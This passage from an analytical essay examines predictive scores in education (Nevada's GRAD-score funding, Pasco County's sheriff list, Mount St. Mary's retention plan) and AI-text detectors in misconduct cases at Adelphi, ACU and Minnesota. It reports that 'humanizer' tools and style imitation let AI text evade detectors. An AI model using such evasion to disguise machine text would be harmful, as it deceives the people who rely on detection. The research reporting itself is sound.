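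The argument depends on that condition, because individual scores would be the better guide if tutoring did most for the pupils with the worst records. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that a school-level ranking also misses struggling children in prosperous districts. Still, five high schools produced 10% of the state's dropouts, and finding those schools doesn't require a decision tree. A list of schools also helps guard against mission creep, because it puts no prediction in a child's file for someone else to find later.

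In October 2023 the department stopped supplying the scores. In a letter to district administrators, it called this a pause while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students. The letter did not mention race or accuracy.

### Prediction and advising at universities

Universities use similar scores to decide which students an adviser should call. Developers often make modest claims about this use. For example, *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) describes its model as an imperfect first-level system for identifying students who need a closer look.

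*Inside the Black Box* (2024), by Denisa Gándara and colleagues, examined how such models treat different groups, using a national survey to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. Among students who earned one, the models wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Hispanic and 19% of Black students, compared with 12% of white and 6% of Asian students. Among those who did not, the models wrongly predicted success for 73% of Asian and 65% of white students, but only 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students.

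Which error does more harm depends on how the university uses the score. If it uses the score to offer help, wrongly predicting success does more harm, because students who need help miss out, and many of them are white or Asian. If an admissions office used the same score to ration places, most of the harm would come from wrongly predicting failure, because the office would turn away Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated.

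The best-known success story is Georgia State University, which has used analytics to prompt its advisers since 2012. Its graduation rate has risen, but that is weak evidence by itself because the university introduced other measures over the same years, such as small emergency grants. Georgia State also led a randomised trial of intensive, data-informed advising for about 10,000 low-income and first-generation students at eleven universities. The trial found no clear effect across the eleven universities combined, although the students advised this way at Georgia State earned more credits and better grades than their control group. That control group already had ordinary advising backed by analytics, so the gain is better evidence that more advisers help than that better predictions do. In a Dutch field experiment, Plak and colleagues (2022) gave some student counsellors an early-warning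 system and found no reduction in dropout.

So there is some support for predictive advising, but not much. That may be enough for an institution that only offers help, because an unnecessary phone call does little harm.

### When a score takes something away

The same score may be good enough for offering help and far too weak for refusing something. Let q be the chance that a flagged student really would fail, B the good done by acting on a correct flag, and C the harm done by acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm when

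q·B > (1−q)·C, which is the same as q > C / (B + C)

Suppose tutoring a student who needs it does ten times as much good as an unneeded session does harm. Tutoring flagged students is then worthwhile if more than 1/11 of them, or 9%, need it. Wisconsin's high-risk label is right a little over 30% of the time, well above that threshold. Now suppose a university wants to use the label to expel students, and expelling someone who would have graduated does ten times as much harm as expelling someone who would have failed does good. The threshold rises to 10/11, or 91%, and the same label falls far below it. A study that validates the label for tutoring therefore cannot justify using it for expulsion, even if the software and the students are identical.

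Removing a student also prevents anyone from checking whether the prediction was right. If staff offer help and the student graduates, the record at least shows that the prediction did not come true. A student the university has removed cannot graduate there, so every removal looks like a correct prediction.

A teacher who knows that a pupil's father has just died can arrange support even if the pupil has not been flagged. But if a funding formula depends only on the score, the school gets no money for that pupil.

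### Nevada's funding formula

Infinite Campus, a company that sells record-keeping software to schools, calculates a "GRAD score" from about 70 facts about each pupil, covering grades, attendance, behaviour and home life. Scores run from 50 to 150 and can change daily. A low score means a poor chance of graduating on time. Education Week (2024) reported that schools in several states use the scores to find pupils who would benefit from special attention. Nevada became the first state to use such a score in its school funding formula.

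Nevada law defines an at-risk pupil as one "within the quintile" of pupils most in need of help to graduate, according to the Nevada Department of Education presentation *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. Around 1 October each year, officials find the score that marks off the lowest fifth of pupils statewide. For each pupil at or below that score, the district receives an extra 35% of the basic grant, or $3,294 in the 2025 fiscal year. Districts do not receive this supplement for pupils who already bring in extra money as English learners or through special education.

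Under the old definition, based on economic need, Nevada had 288,000 at-risk pupils in 2023. In 2024 it had about 63,000, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group, testified that the state had chosen how many pupils it wanted to serve and worked backwards from that number. The wording of the law supports part of this complaint. It fixes the share at a fifth of pupils, so measured need would barely rise even if every child in Nevada fell behind next year.

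*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state, makes the best case for the score. Eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, a common stand-in for poverty, covers 82% of Nevada's pupils, so it does little to narrow down who should get the money. The same money spread over 288,000 pupils would have come to about $720 each. The score also picks out children with evident difficulties. In the state's English test, 60% of at-risk pupils were at the lowest level, against 26% of the others. About 46% of Black pupils and 9% of white pupils counted as at risk, a gap that in Nevada directs money towards the schools that Black pupils attend.

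But Tanner and colleagues begin their argument for better targeting with "assuming Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies" the risk, and they do not check the scores against who graduated. The at-risk group overlaps with pupils who have low test results partly because academic performance is one of the algorithm's inputs. Most of the weakest readers are also outside the group. Of every 100 pupils, about 20 are at risk, and 12 of those are at the lowest level in English. About 21 of the other 80 are at that level too. Some of those 21 attract other funding, but none attract at-risk funding.

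The group of at-risk pupils also changes quickly. Of the 63,047 pupils counted as at-risk in 2022–23, 47% were no longer counted a year later, while 27,154 others had joined, for a total of 60,793. Many had moved away, but 16,984 left the count because their scores had changed. Under direct certification, which identifies poor children through their families' benefits, 28% would have left the count. Washoe County lost 1,833 of its 5,057 at-risk pupils, a loss worth about $6 million at the 2025 rate. Direct certification would have cut its count by 7%.

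A counsellor in Wisconsin would be glad to see a pupil leave the high-risk group. But in Nevada, a school that persuades a pupil to attend regularly may raise the pupil's score above the cutoff and lose $3,294. Tanner and colleagues treat the turnover mainly as a budgeting problem. The incentive is also flawed, though they offer no evidence that schools have responded to it.

Nevada's legislators rewrote the definition in public, which largely meets Koops's demand that institutions acknowledge a new use. But testing came late. The State Board of Education asked for an analysis in December 2024, when officials had been using the score to set budgets for more than a year. Tanner and colleagues still described it as the current indicator in October 2025. Hernandez (2026) reported in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* that by November 2026 state and district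 officials were proposing changes to the wider formula to steady funding for districts with falling enrolment.

### The survey at Mount St. Mary's

In autumn 2015, the president of Mount St. Mary's University, a Catholic university in Maryland, wanted to use predictions about new students to improve the university's retention rate. The story broke in January 2016. The best evidence is a set of emails that the student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, published in *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*.

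In July 2015, staff at Mount St. Mary's learned that first-year students would take a survey at orientation to help the university develop better admissions measures. Students instead read in the introduction that the survey was a valuable tool for discovering more about themselves and that "there are no wrong answers". On 21 August, the evening before they took it, the provost asked the president, Simon Newman, how the university might use the results. Newman replied that his short-term goal was "to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th" of September, which would raise retention by 4–5%.

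The date mattered because the university calculated retention from the students enrolled on 25 September. In a hypothetical class of 450, if 350 students return for a second year, retention is 350/450, or 77.8%. If 22 of the 100 who leave do so before the count, retention rises to 350/428, or 81.8%, even though no more students return.

That works only if the predictions are nearly perfect. With the precision of Wisconsin's high-risk label, about 7 of the 22 would have left and 15 would have stayed. Retention would then be 335/428, or 78.3%, so the university would have gained half a percentage point by sending away 15 students who were going to return. Greg Murry, who ran the first-year course in which students took the survey, told Newman that the university lacked the information to pick the right people and might remove some who would succeed. Murry said, and a colleague who was present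 confirmed, that Newman answered that there would be "some collateral damage".

No student had to leave. The president's office extended the deadline for names to 2 October, but staff supplied none by then and the plan lapsed. The emails do not show that anyone ranked students by their survey answers. In September Newman asked Murry for a list based on professors' judgments, so the documents do not support accounts in which a survey score determined which students were selected.

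The trustees defended the programme in a *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees*, which described an effort to find and help struggling students in their first six weeks and refund the tuition of any who decided to leave after a supportive conversation. Newman denied that removing first-year students who were doing badly had ever been a goal. The wider programme may well have had the respectable aim of sparing students debt for a degree they would not finish, but that aim doesn't explain why students had to leave before the count, or why the email measured success in points of retention. Newman dismissed two faculty members who had opposed the plan, later reinstated them, and resigned on 29 February 2016.

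### School records on a sheriff's list

The school district in Pasco County, Florida, tracked grades, attendance and behaviour in an early-warning system and shared the data with the sheriff's office, whose deputies worked in district schools. In November 2020 Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi reported in the Tampa Bay Times that the office had combined this data with child-welfare files and its own records to make a list of children who might "fall into a life of crime". The list had 420 names, from schools with more than 30,000 pupils. A single D grade or three absences in a quarter was enough to mark a child "at risk" in one of the 16 categories used to make the list.

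The sheriff's office did not tell the children or their parents. Kurt Browning, the schools superintendent, said he had not known about this use of the data but was not concerned, because the agreement restricted the sheriff to official law-enforcement purposes. This is the clearest example of mission creep among the cases where people put student scores to a new use. Teachers had recorded poor grades so that someone could help students with their schoolwork, and an analyst in another agency counted them towards a forecast of crime.

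The sheriff's office said it used the list only to offer mentoring and resources. Its 2018 manual, which CAIR Florida's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022) reproduces as an exhibit, partly supports this, since it tells school officers to match at-risk children with support and explore alternatives to arrest. But it also tells them to look for students "at-risk of developing into prolific offenders" and to cultivate relationships that would reveal "the seeds of criminal activity". A child who confided in such an officer could not know whether the officer was offering support or looking for signs of criminal activity.

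Sheriff Chris Nocco later told the Associated Press (2021) that his office had "never relied on grades, attendance or school discipline" to mark a child as a future criminal. That claim is difficult to reconcile with the manual. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cites, told the Tampa Bay Times that the method would produce a large pool of children, most of whom would never get into serious trouble. No one has published a precision figure for the list, but serious offending is rare among children, and a low base rate lowers precision.

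In May 2021, during a federal inquiry into student privacy, the district ended school officers' access to the early-warning data. A sheriff's analyst on the district's threat-assessment team kept access, and the sheriff's office agreed to record what it viewed and why. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that the sheriff admitted constitutional violations in a December 2024 settlement. That case concerned a separate programme, in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on a list of "prolific offenders", some of them under 18. The settlement did not decide whether the office could lawfully use school records to make its list of children.

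## Detector scores as proof of misconduct at Adelphi and Australian Catholic University

### Similarity scores

Many universities got their first AI-text detector as an addition to software they already used to find copied text. The best-known product, Turnitin, compares each essay with a large store of web pages, publications and earlier student work, and reports a similarity score, the share of the essay that matches other texts. Plagiarism depends on whether the student gave credit for the matching words, which only a reader can judge.

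A 2,000-word essay with a similarity score of 25% has 500 words that match other text. If 220 of them are in quotation marks, 200 are in the reference list and 80 are in stock phrases, the student has plagiarised nothing. Another essay of the same length might score only 5% but contain a 100-word paragraph copied from a website. A tutor who started with the higher score would question the wrong student. An essay bought from a ghostwriter would score close to zero.

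Turnitin has long told customers that a similarity score is not a finding of plagiarism. People call it the plagiarism score anyway, and some departments have set a percentage above which they treat an essay as suspect. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) describes Turnitin as "the text matching tool that checks for unoriginal material", which treats a count of matching text as a judgment about originality.

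A cut-off is defensible on practical grounds, since a tutor with 300 essays has to choose which to check first. It also did limited harm, because Turnitin's report highlights each match and shows its source. A tutor can see that a match is a quotation, and an accused student can point to the quotation marks.

In 2023 Turnitin added an AI-text detector. Shortly before the release, Australian Catholic University's *Key Academic Integrity Policy Update* told staff that the result would appear as a button in the existing originality report and that students would not see it. Lecturers were used to finding evidence in that report. But the new percentage came with no source that a lecturer or student could check a highlighted sentence against, because a chatbot's text usually exists nowhere else.

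### How a detector arrives at 100%

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model goes through it word by word and estimates, at each point, how likely every possible next word is. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gave every word a 1 in 10 chance, and 50 if the chance was 1 in 50. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. People use less likely words, and their predictability varies more from one sentence to the next, which is known as burstiness. GPTZero, a widely used detector, relies on both measures, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that compared three commercial products in June 2026. The method's weakness is that some people also write predictably.

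Other detectors, such as the commercial product Pangram, are neural networks trained on human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that the network wrongly flags and train it further on such cases, which they say pushes the false positive rate towards zero. Nobody specifies which features of a text should count, so even a very accurate detector doesn't give an accused student a reason for its verdict that they could respond to.

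Detectors usually score a long text in pieces. Turnitin has described cutting an essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, giving each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and combining the results. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, researchers turned Pangram's labels into a percentage in the simplest way, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) explains:

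score = 100 × flagged segments / all segments

If a 900-word essay has three segments and all three cross the threshold, it scores 100%. The score is the share of the essay that the classifier flags as AI writing, not the probability that AI wrote the essay, let alone that the student broke a rule.

The same student wrote all three segments, so a habit of style that misled the classifier in the opening paragraphs would probably run through the rest. If each segment had a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. Because the errors are probably related, a false score of 100% is much more likely than that. Only testing the detector on whole essays that people are known to have written themselves would show how often it happens.

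### How often detectors accuse the wrong person

Early detectors often flagged human writing as AI-generated, and detectors still have a reputation for it, but the best current products very rarely do. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four language models write matching passages. At a threshold halfway up the scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1% and 3% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and Originality.ai 0.1%, though Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by one model. A free detector built on older technology was useless because it flagged 95% of the human passages.

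Later tests also showed a low rate of false accusations. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established writers, all published before 2022. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) included 306 research abstracts from 2013–15. Two larger tests covered only Pangram. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used 5,000 abstracts, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used 20,100 web pages from a control period.

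| Human texts tested | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages in six everyday genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 495 passages from blogs, fiction and science | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 306 research abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 5,000 research abstracts | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | not tested | not tested |

In November 2026, *Frontier models need only one text* reported no false positives for a newer version of Pangram and few for general AI models instructed to do the same job.

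A detector that makes no mistakes on n texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For 1,992 passages that is 0.15%, or 15 in every 10,000 honest students. Hardly any of these texts were student essays. The closest match is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which tested Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays written before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI". Pangram made many more mistakes when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". GPTZero's errors rose only slightly with that change, but about tenfold when the researchers loosened the confidence threshold as well. A disciplinary office that accuses students whose work is labelled "mixed" may therefore make false accusations much more often than the table suggests.

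The people who choose a detector's threshold are also rarely held responsible for mistakes. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then set the threshold to stay below it. At a cap of 0.5%, only the detector Pangram met the limit without missing many more AI texts. A lecturer reading a detector's percentage score has usually not set such a limit.

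None of these tests covers Turnitin's detector, which both Adelphi and Australian Catholic University used. Turnitin claimed in 2023 that its false positive rate was below 1% for documents in which it finds more than 20% AI writing. If the rate is 1%, the detector catches 80% of AI-written essays, and 10% of essays are AI-written, then the precision would be 90% by the earlier formula. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would be 99%. The 10% assumption roughly matches Turnitin's figure for Australia, where a tenth of submissions contained more than 80% AI text (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*).

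That is good evidence that software wrote much of the text, and the claim that detectors are no better than a coin toss is out of date. It is weaker evidence of misconduct, because Turnitin also found some AI use in 53.6% of Australian submissions and many courses allow some. The 10% also comes from a detector, so using it to calculate the detector's precision is partly circular.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. If a detector falsely flags ten of 10,000 honest students, the overall rate is 0.1%. But if eight of those ten belong to a group of 100 students with an unusually regular style, the rate in that group is 8%. Collections of reviews and abstracts cannot rule this out because they do not record which writers are autistic or had a tutor's help.

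### Editing, disguise and second-language writing

A student may write an essay and ask a chatbot to improve the English. Karr and colleagues simulated this by having Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts. When the model was given only the abstract and polished its prose, the detector Pangram flagged 64% of the rewrites of older abstracts and 80% of the rewrites of recent ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers then ran all the AI rewrites, including abstracts the model had written from scratch, through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" sold to disguise machine text. More than 96% escaped both detectors.

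Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their figures support this for the texts they tested, but "honest editing" is a generous description, because the prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose and did not limit the model to correcting grammar. Australian Catholic University bans paraphrasing tools unless an assignment allows them, so a flag on such an essay there could be correct. At a university that permits language help, the same flag would cast suspicion on a student who had obeyed the rules. The University of Divinity, also in Australia, requires academic staff to know that its detector will pick up common grammar software (*Academic Integrity Procedure*, 2025).

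Tests disagree about how well detectors catch disguised AI text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught almost all longer passages after a different humanizer, StealthGPT, had rewritten them, while GPTZero missed about half or more. Humanizers and detectors both change every few months, so either result may soon be out of date. Simpler methods also get some AI text past detectors. When Epoch AI gave chatbots five samples of an author's prose to imitate, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the output, and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* found that Pangram missed between 26% and 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field. A low score is therefore weak evidence of innocence, as is the absence of a flag in a proctored exam.

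The best-known evidence about second-language writers is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University. They ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-generated but made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The likely cause was low perplexity, meaning that the text was predictable, which detectors treat as a sign of AI writing. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the rate fell to about 12%.

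That study no longer reflects how the leading products perform. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* reports that the Pangram version released in May 2026 wrongly flags non-native writers less often than earlier versions did. But the large tests above do not give a separate false-positive rate for second-language students, who are also the most likely to use a translation or grammar tool. A lecturer cannot assume that a rate measured on established bloggers applies to these students.

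### Turnitin's warning

Turnitin warns on its website that its AI reports "may not always be accurate" and should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student" (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, for the Australian broadcaster ABC). The company recommends further scrutiny and human judgment. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* similarly bars using a detector result as the only evidence for an allegation.

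Turnitin clearly warns against using the score as the sole basis for a misconduct case, which rebuts any claim that it sold the score as proof. But an institution can heed the warning by adding just one other reason, even if the score makes up nearly all of the case. That reason may not be independent of the score, because a marker who has just read "100%" will notice a bland sentence they would otherwise have passed over. According to an article published by UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, interviews there suggest a widening gap between policy and practice.

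### Orion Newby's essay

Orion Newby, who is autistic, entered Adelphi University in New York State in August 2024 and joined a programme that gives autistic students individual support. That November he submitted a history essay that one of the programme's tutors had helped him with. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him for using AI. Justice Randy Sue Marber (2026) describes what happened next in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*.

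Oelze relied on a Turnitin score of 100% to conclude that AI had produced the essay. Oelze also reported that Newby denied this but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar and can also generate text. Newby said that Oelze asked whether he had used Grammarly to write the essay and that he answered no. Both accounts could be true if he had used it only for corrections. Whether he had done so mattered more than the Turnitin score, which could not settle the question.

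Newby objected in writing on the day of the report. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. On 3 December the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or the university would block his registration.

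The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had been "under the impression" that Lacombe's team would consider the file and make its own decision. "Instead, it seems like their system defaults you as responsible" unless the student contests the claim again, he wrote, and he advised Newby to do so. The integrity office had treated Oelze's report as the finding rather than as a concern to investigate, and this gave the detector score most of its weight.

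Newby appealed to Lacombe, as the notice instructed. Two days later Lacombe rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that Oelze's evidence and reasoning met their standards. Newby then sued under Article 78, the New York procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies and, in cases like this, private universities. In such a case the court decides whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to comply substantially with its own rules, and does not reassess the essay itself.

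On 28 January 2026 Marber found for Newby on both grounds. The email undermined the accusation so badly that the finding had no valid basis. Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, which its student bill of rights promised, and Lacombe had failed to consider the two contrary detector results. Since Lacombe both issued the decision and handled the appeal, the right to appeal meant little. Marber annulled the finding, rescinded the sanction and ordered Adelphi to expunge the record, but did not grant the tuition refund Newby had also requested.

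The law firm LCW describes the ruling as a decision that Adelphi lacked a rational basis and broke its own procedures. This is more accurate than CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, which reported that the court found Newby had not used AI. The opinion contains no such finding. It describes a conversation with the professor, an exchange of documents and an appeal that took two days, but not the misconduct hearing that another law firm, Steptoe, refers to.

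In its defence, Adelphi said in court papers that Oelze had considered the essay's content as well as its Turnitin score, and that he had ten years' experience of grading thousands of papers, Newsday reported. The university called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool". Oelze had recommended only a mild sanction, a three-hour course. But the student's parents learned that a second finding could have led to expulsion, so the record mattered more than the course. One of the other signs against the student, Newsday reported from the lawsuit, was that the essay seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student. A professor who knows that a student works with a tutor should first rule out tutoring as the explanation.

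The two scores of 0% were not strong evidence either. A detector that rarely flags anything will clear guilty students as well as innocent ones, and Newby's family had chosen which detectors to use. Even leading detectors disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram detected AI while GPTZero classified the article as human-written. Marber criticized the university for relying on one detector and ignoring two others without giving a reason, but she did not hold that the parents' detectors were right.

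### Referrals at Australian Catholic University

In the notice announcing Turnitin's detector, Australian Catholic University (ACU) told staff to use it with caution and watch for false positives, and promised to test it. By February 2024, ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters* gave the Turnitin originality report as an example of evidence a lecturer could attach to an allegation. Penalties ranged from compulsory training to the loss of a degree.

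The guidance also listed other signs of AI use, including "correct grammar", fewer typing errors, bland expression, irrelevant information and an absence of references. Some are worth pursuing, especially quotations and references that don't exist, which anyone can check. Others also fit the work of a careful student or a weak one. The list was so long that a lecturer who saw a high detector score could nearly always find a second piece of evidence, and so meet the rule against relying on the score alone.

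The ABC obtained internal documents showing almost 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct at ACU in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, told Bergin that the figures were "substantially overstated". She said that ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI, and that the university immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence.

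These figures suggest that at most about one in nine AI referrals led to a confirmed AI breach. If 5,400 of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else, so at most about 600 confirmed breaches did not involve AI, unless some AI referrals led to findings of another kind. Half of all confirmed breaches did not involve AI, so at most about 600 did. Either the documents greatly overstated the AI referrals, as Broadley says, or most of the students whom staff referred for AI use were never found to have committed that breach. Some of these students may have received a finding of "poor academic practice", which ACU records but does not count as misconduct. The university would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

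Madeleine, a nursing student whom Bergin interviewed, was accused of misconduct during her final placement, while she was applying for jobs. ACU took six months to clear her. In the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate position. Opening an investigation required only a suspicion, but it was a consequential decision even without a formal penalty.

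A report marked 84% of a paramedic student's essay as AI-written. He submitted dozens of pages in his defence and asked for the university's additional evidence. The university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. The ABC also saw emails in which integrity officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories. It is reasonable to ask for notes and drafts because they can show how an essay developed. But a search history reveals far more about a person's life, and a student who refuses to hand it over can look guilty. Broadley said ACU no longer asks for these materials.

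Bergin's documents indicated that ACU regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone, which is hard to reconcile with such cases being dismissed immediately. Officers may have dismissed them once they reached them, after students had waited months. Broadley admitted that investigations had not always been timely, said the university regretted the effect on some students, and reported significant improvements.

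In March 2025 Australian Catholic University (2025) told staff that it would pilot turning the AI indicator off while keeping similarity reports. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an account by the consultancy CAQA, lists the university's concerns as including the tool's reliability and its inability to separate light assistance from full generation. Bergin reported that internal documents showed the university had known of problems for more than a year. Lecturers could still refer students, but now had to bring other evidence. Students continued to complain on social media about accusations, and one said the university suspected AI in a line giving a patient's heart rate.

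### Teachers' judgment in Minnesota

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an exam he took on 5 August 2024. The rules allowed course materials but not AI. The four staff members who graded the exam suspected that AI had written one section. They gave ChatGPT the exam questions and compared its answers with Yang's, instead of asking it whether it had written his, as some teachers do. One grader, Peter Huckfeldt, wrote that the similarities "seemed extremely unlikely to be coincidental", the Minnesota Daily reported. Yang's answer also used an acronym that was not in the preparatory reading.

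Yang denied using AI and had far more opportunity to say so than Newby. He sent a 35-page reply and had an advocate represent him at a formal hearing in November, where both sides questioned witnesses. Administrative law judge Megan McKenzie (2025), who rejected a separate complaint about the university's handling of his data, writes in *Order of Dismissal* that the panel voted 5–0 against him. A vice provost who had not sat on the panel upheld the expulsion on appeal.

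Sources disagree on whether a detector decided Yang's case. Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025) says the hearing relied heavily on GPTZero. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence but on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, irrelevant sources, missing citations, and Yang's excuses and inconsistent testimony. A score was in the file, and Yang's advocate told the panel that the disputed section had an 89% likelihood of AI use, compared with less than 30% for other answers, and that the question made up only 6.6% of the exam. The panel's stated reasons could support its decision without the score, but nobody can know whether its members would have read the answers the same way without seeing it.

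Teachers' judgment needs testing as much as software does. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who used chatbots heavily for writing misjudged only one of 300 articles by majority vote. That supports the idea that experienced readers can recognize AI-generated text, but the five were a selected group, and nobody tested the Minnesota graders. Two competent answers to the same technical question will share some phrases, so the graders' comparison of Yang's answer with ChatGPT's would have been stronger with other candidates' answers as a control, to show how much closer Yang's was.

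Yang alleged that one professor had edited the ChatGPT text by removing a summary paragraph and some formatting, differences that a court filing called trivial. When Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers at the hearing, the chair stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence", according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). That is a normal rule for a hearing, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and the rule left the panel with only the graders' comparison.

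A federal court dismissed Yang's civil rights claim in October 2025, and on 2 February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld his expulsion, finding substantial evidence for the panel's conclusion that he had probably used AI. Yang had lost his place in the doctoral program and his legal right to stay in the United States, while Newby had faced a workshop. Yang's heavier penalty was upheld because the university had followed its procedure and given reasons that did not depend on a detector score.

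In England and Wales, a student who has exhausted a university's procedures can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA cannot overrule academic judgment, but its guidance requires a judgment about plagiarism to rest on evidence, and its good practice framework puts the burden of proof on the university. In complaints about AI, it therefore considers whether the university followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision on the evidence it had, without trying to establish for itself who wrote the essay. By that standard, Adelphi would have had to explain why it rejected Newby's two contrary scores, and ACU could not have left students to prove their innocence with their search histories.

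## Teachers who ask chat assistants to mark work and detect cheating

The graders in Minnesota had ChatGPT answer the exam questions and compared its answers with Haishan Yang's. Earlier, in May 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught agricultural science at Texas A&M University–Commerce, pasted his students' last essays of the semester into ChatGPT and asked it directly whether it had written them.

Mumm told the class that he had tested each paper twice and that ChatGPT had identified every one as its own writing, according to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023). He planned to give everyone an "X", for incomplete, and flagged essays a zero. The Washington Post, whose story the Sun Journal carried, obtained his email and a comment he had left on one student's work: "I have to gauge what you are learning not a computer." A grade should measure what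 the student has learned, and a teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay has reason to withhold the grade while he finds out, but ChatGPT could not determine whether one had.

### Why a chatbot cannot recognise its own work

The numbers that determine a language model's word choices are set during training, and writing an essay for a student does not change them. When a teacher later opens a new conversation, the model has only the teacher's question and the pasted text to work from. OpenAI may have the student's conversation on its servers, but the model cannot search other customers' chats. Some assistants can now look up earlier conversations from the same account, but this would help only if the student had used the teacher's account.

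The model answers anyway because it produces a plausible continuation of whatever it receives, and "yes" can be plausible even when it is false. The Independent's *Texas professor misuses ChatGPT and fails most of class for AI plagiarism* noted that OpenAI and outside observers had warned that ChatGPT was not fully reliable at detecting AI text. The detector tests described earlier found that newer general models can do much better with careful instructions. Even then, they classify text by its style and have no record of having written it.

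Mumm's results had a simpler problem, which he could have noticed without knowing how a language model works. If a test says yes to every paper, its detection rate and its false positive rate are both 100%, and the earlier formula for precision reduces to the base rate:

precision = 1·p / (1·p + 1·(1−p)) = p

If one student in ten had used ChatGPT, so had one in ten of the flagged students, which means the teacher learned nothing from the test. Running it twice could show only that the answer was stable. He could have checked the test better in a minute by pasting in an essay from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

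Texas A&M University-Commerce stated that nobody failed the class or was barred from graduating over the matter, and that some students had received a temporary grade of X, for incomplete. It cleared several students, one admitted using ChatGPT, and several others chose to write a new assignment. Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023) had reported that, according to one student's partner, some seniors were temporarily denied their diplomas. Both accounts could be true if the incomplete grades delayed the paperwork. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) reported that Mumm later reversed his position.

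The new assignments do not show how many students had cheated, because an honest student about to start a job may find it quicker to write another essay than to prove they wrote the last one. The university also said it was working to adopt AI detection tools, which at least have measurable error rates.

### From comments to marks

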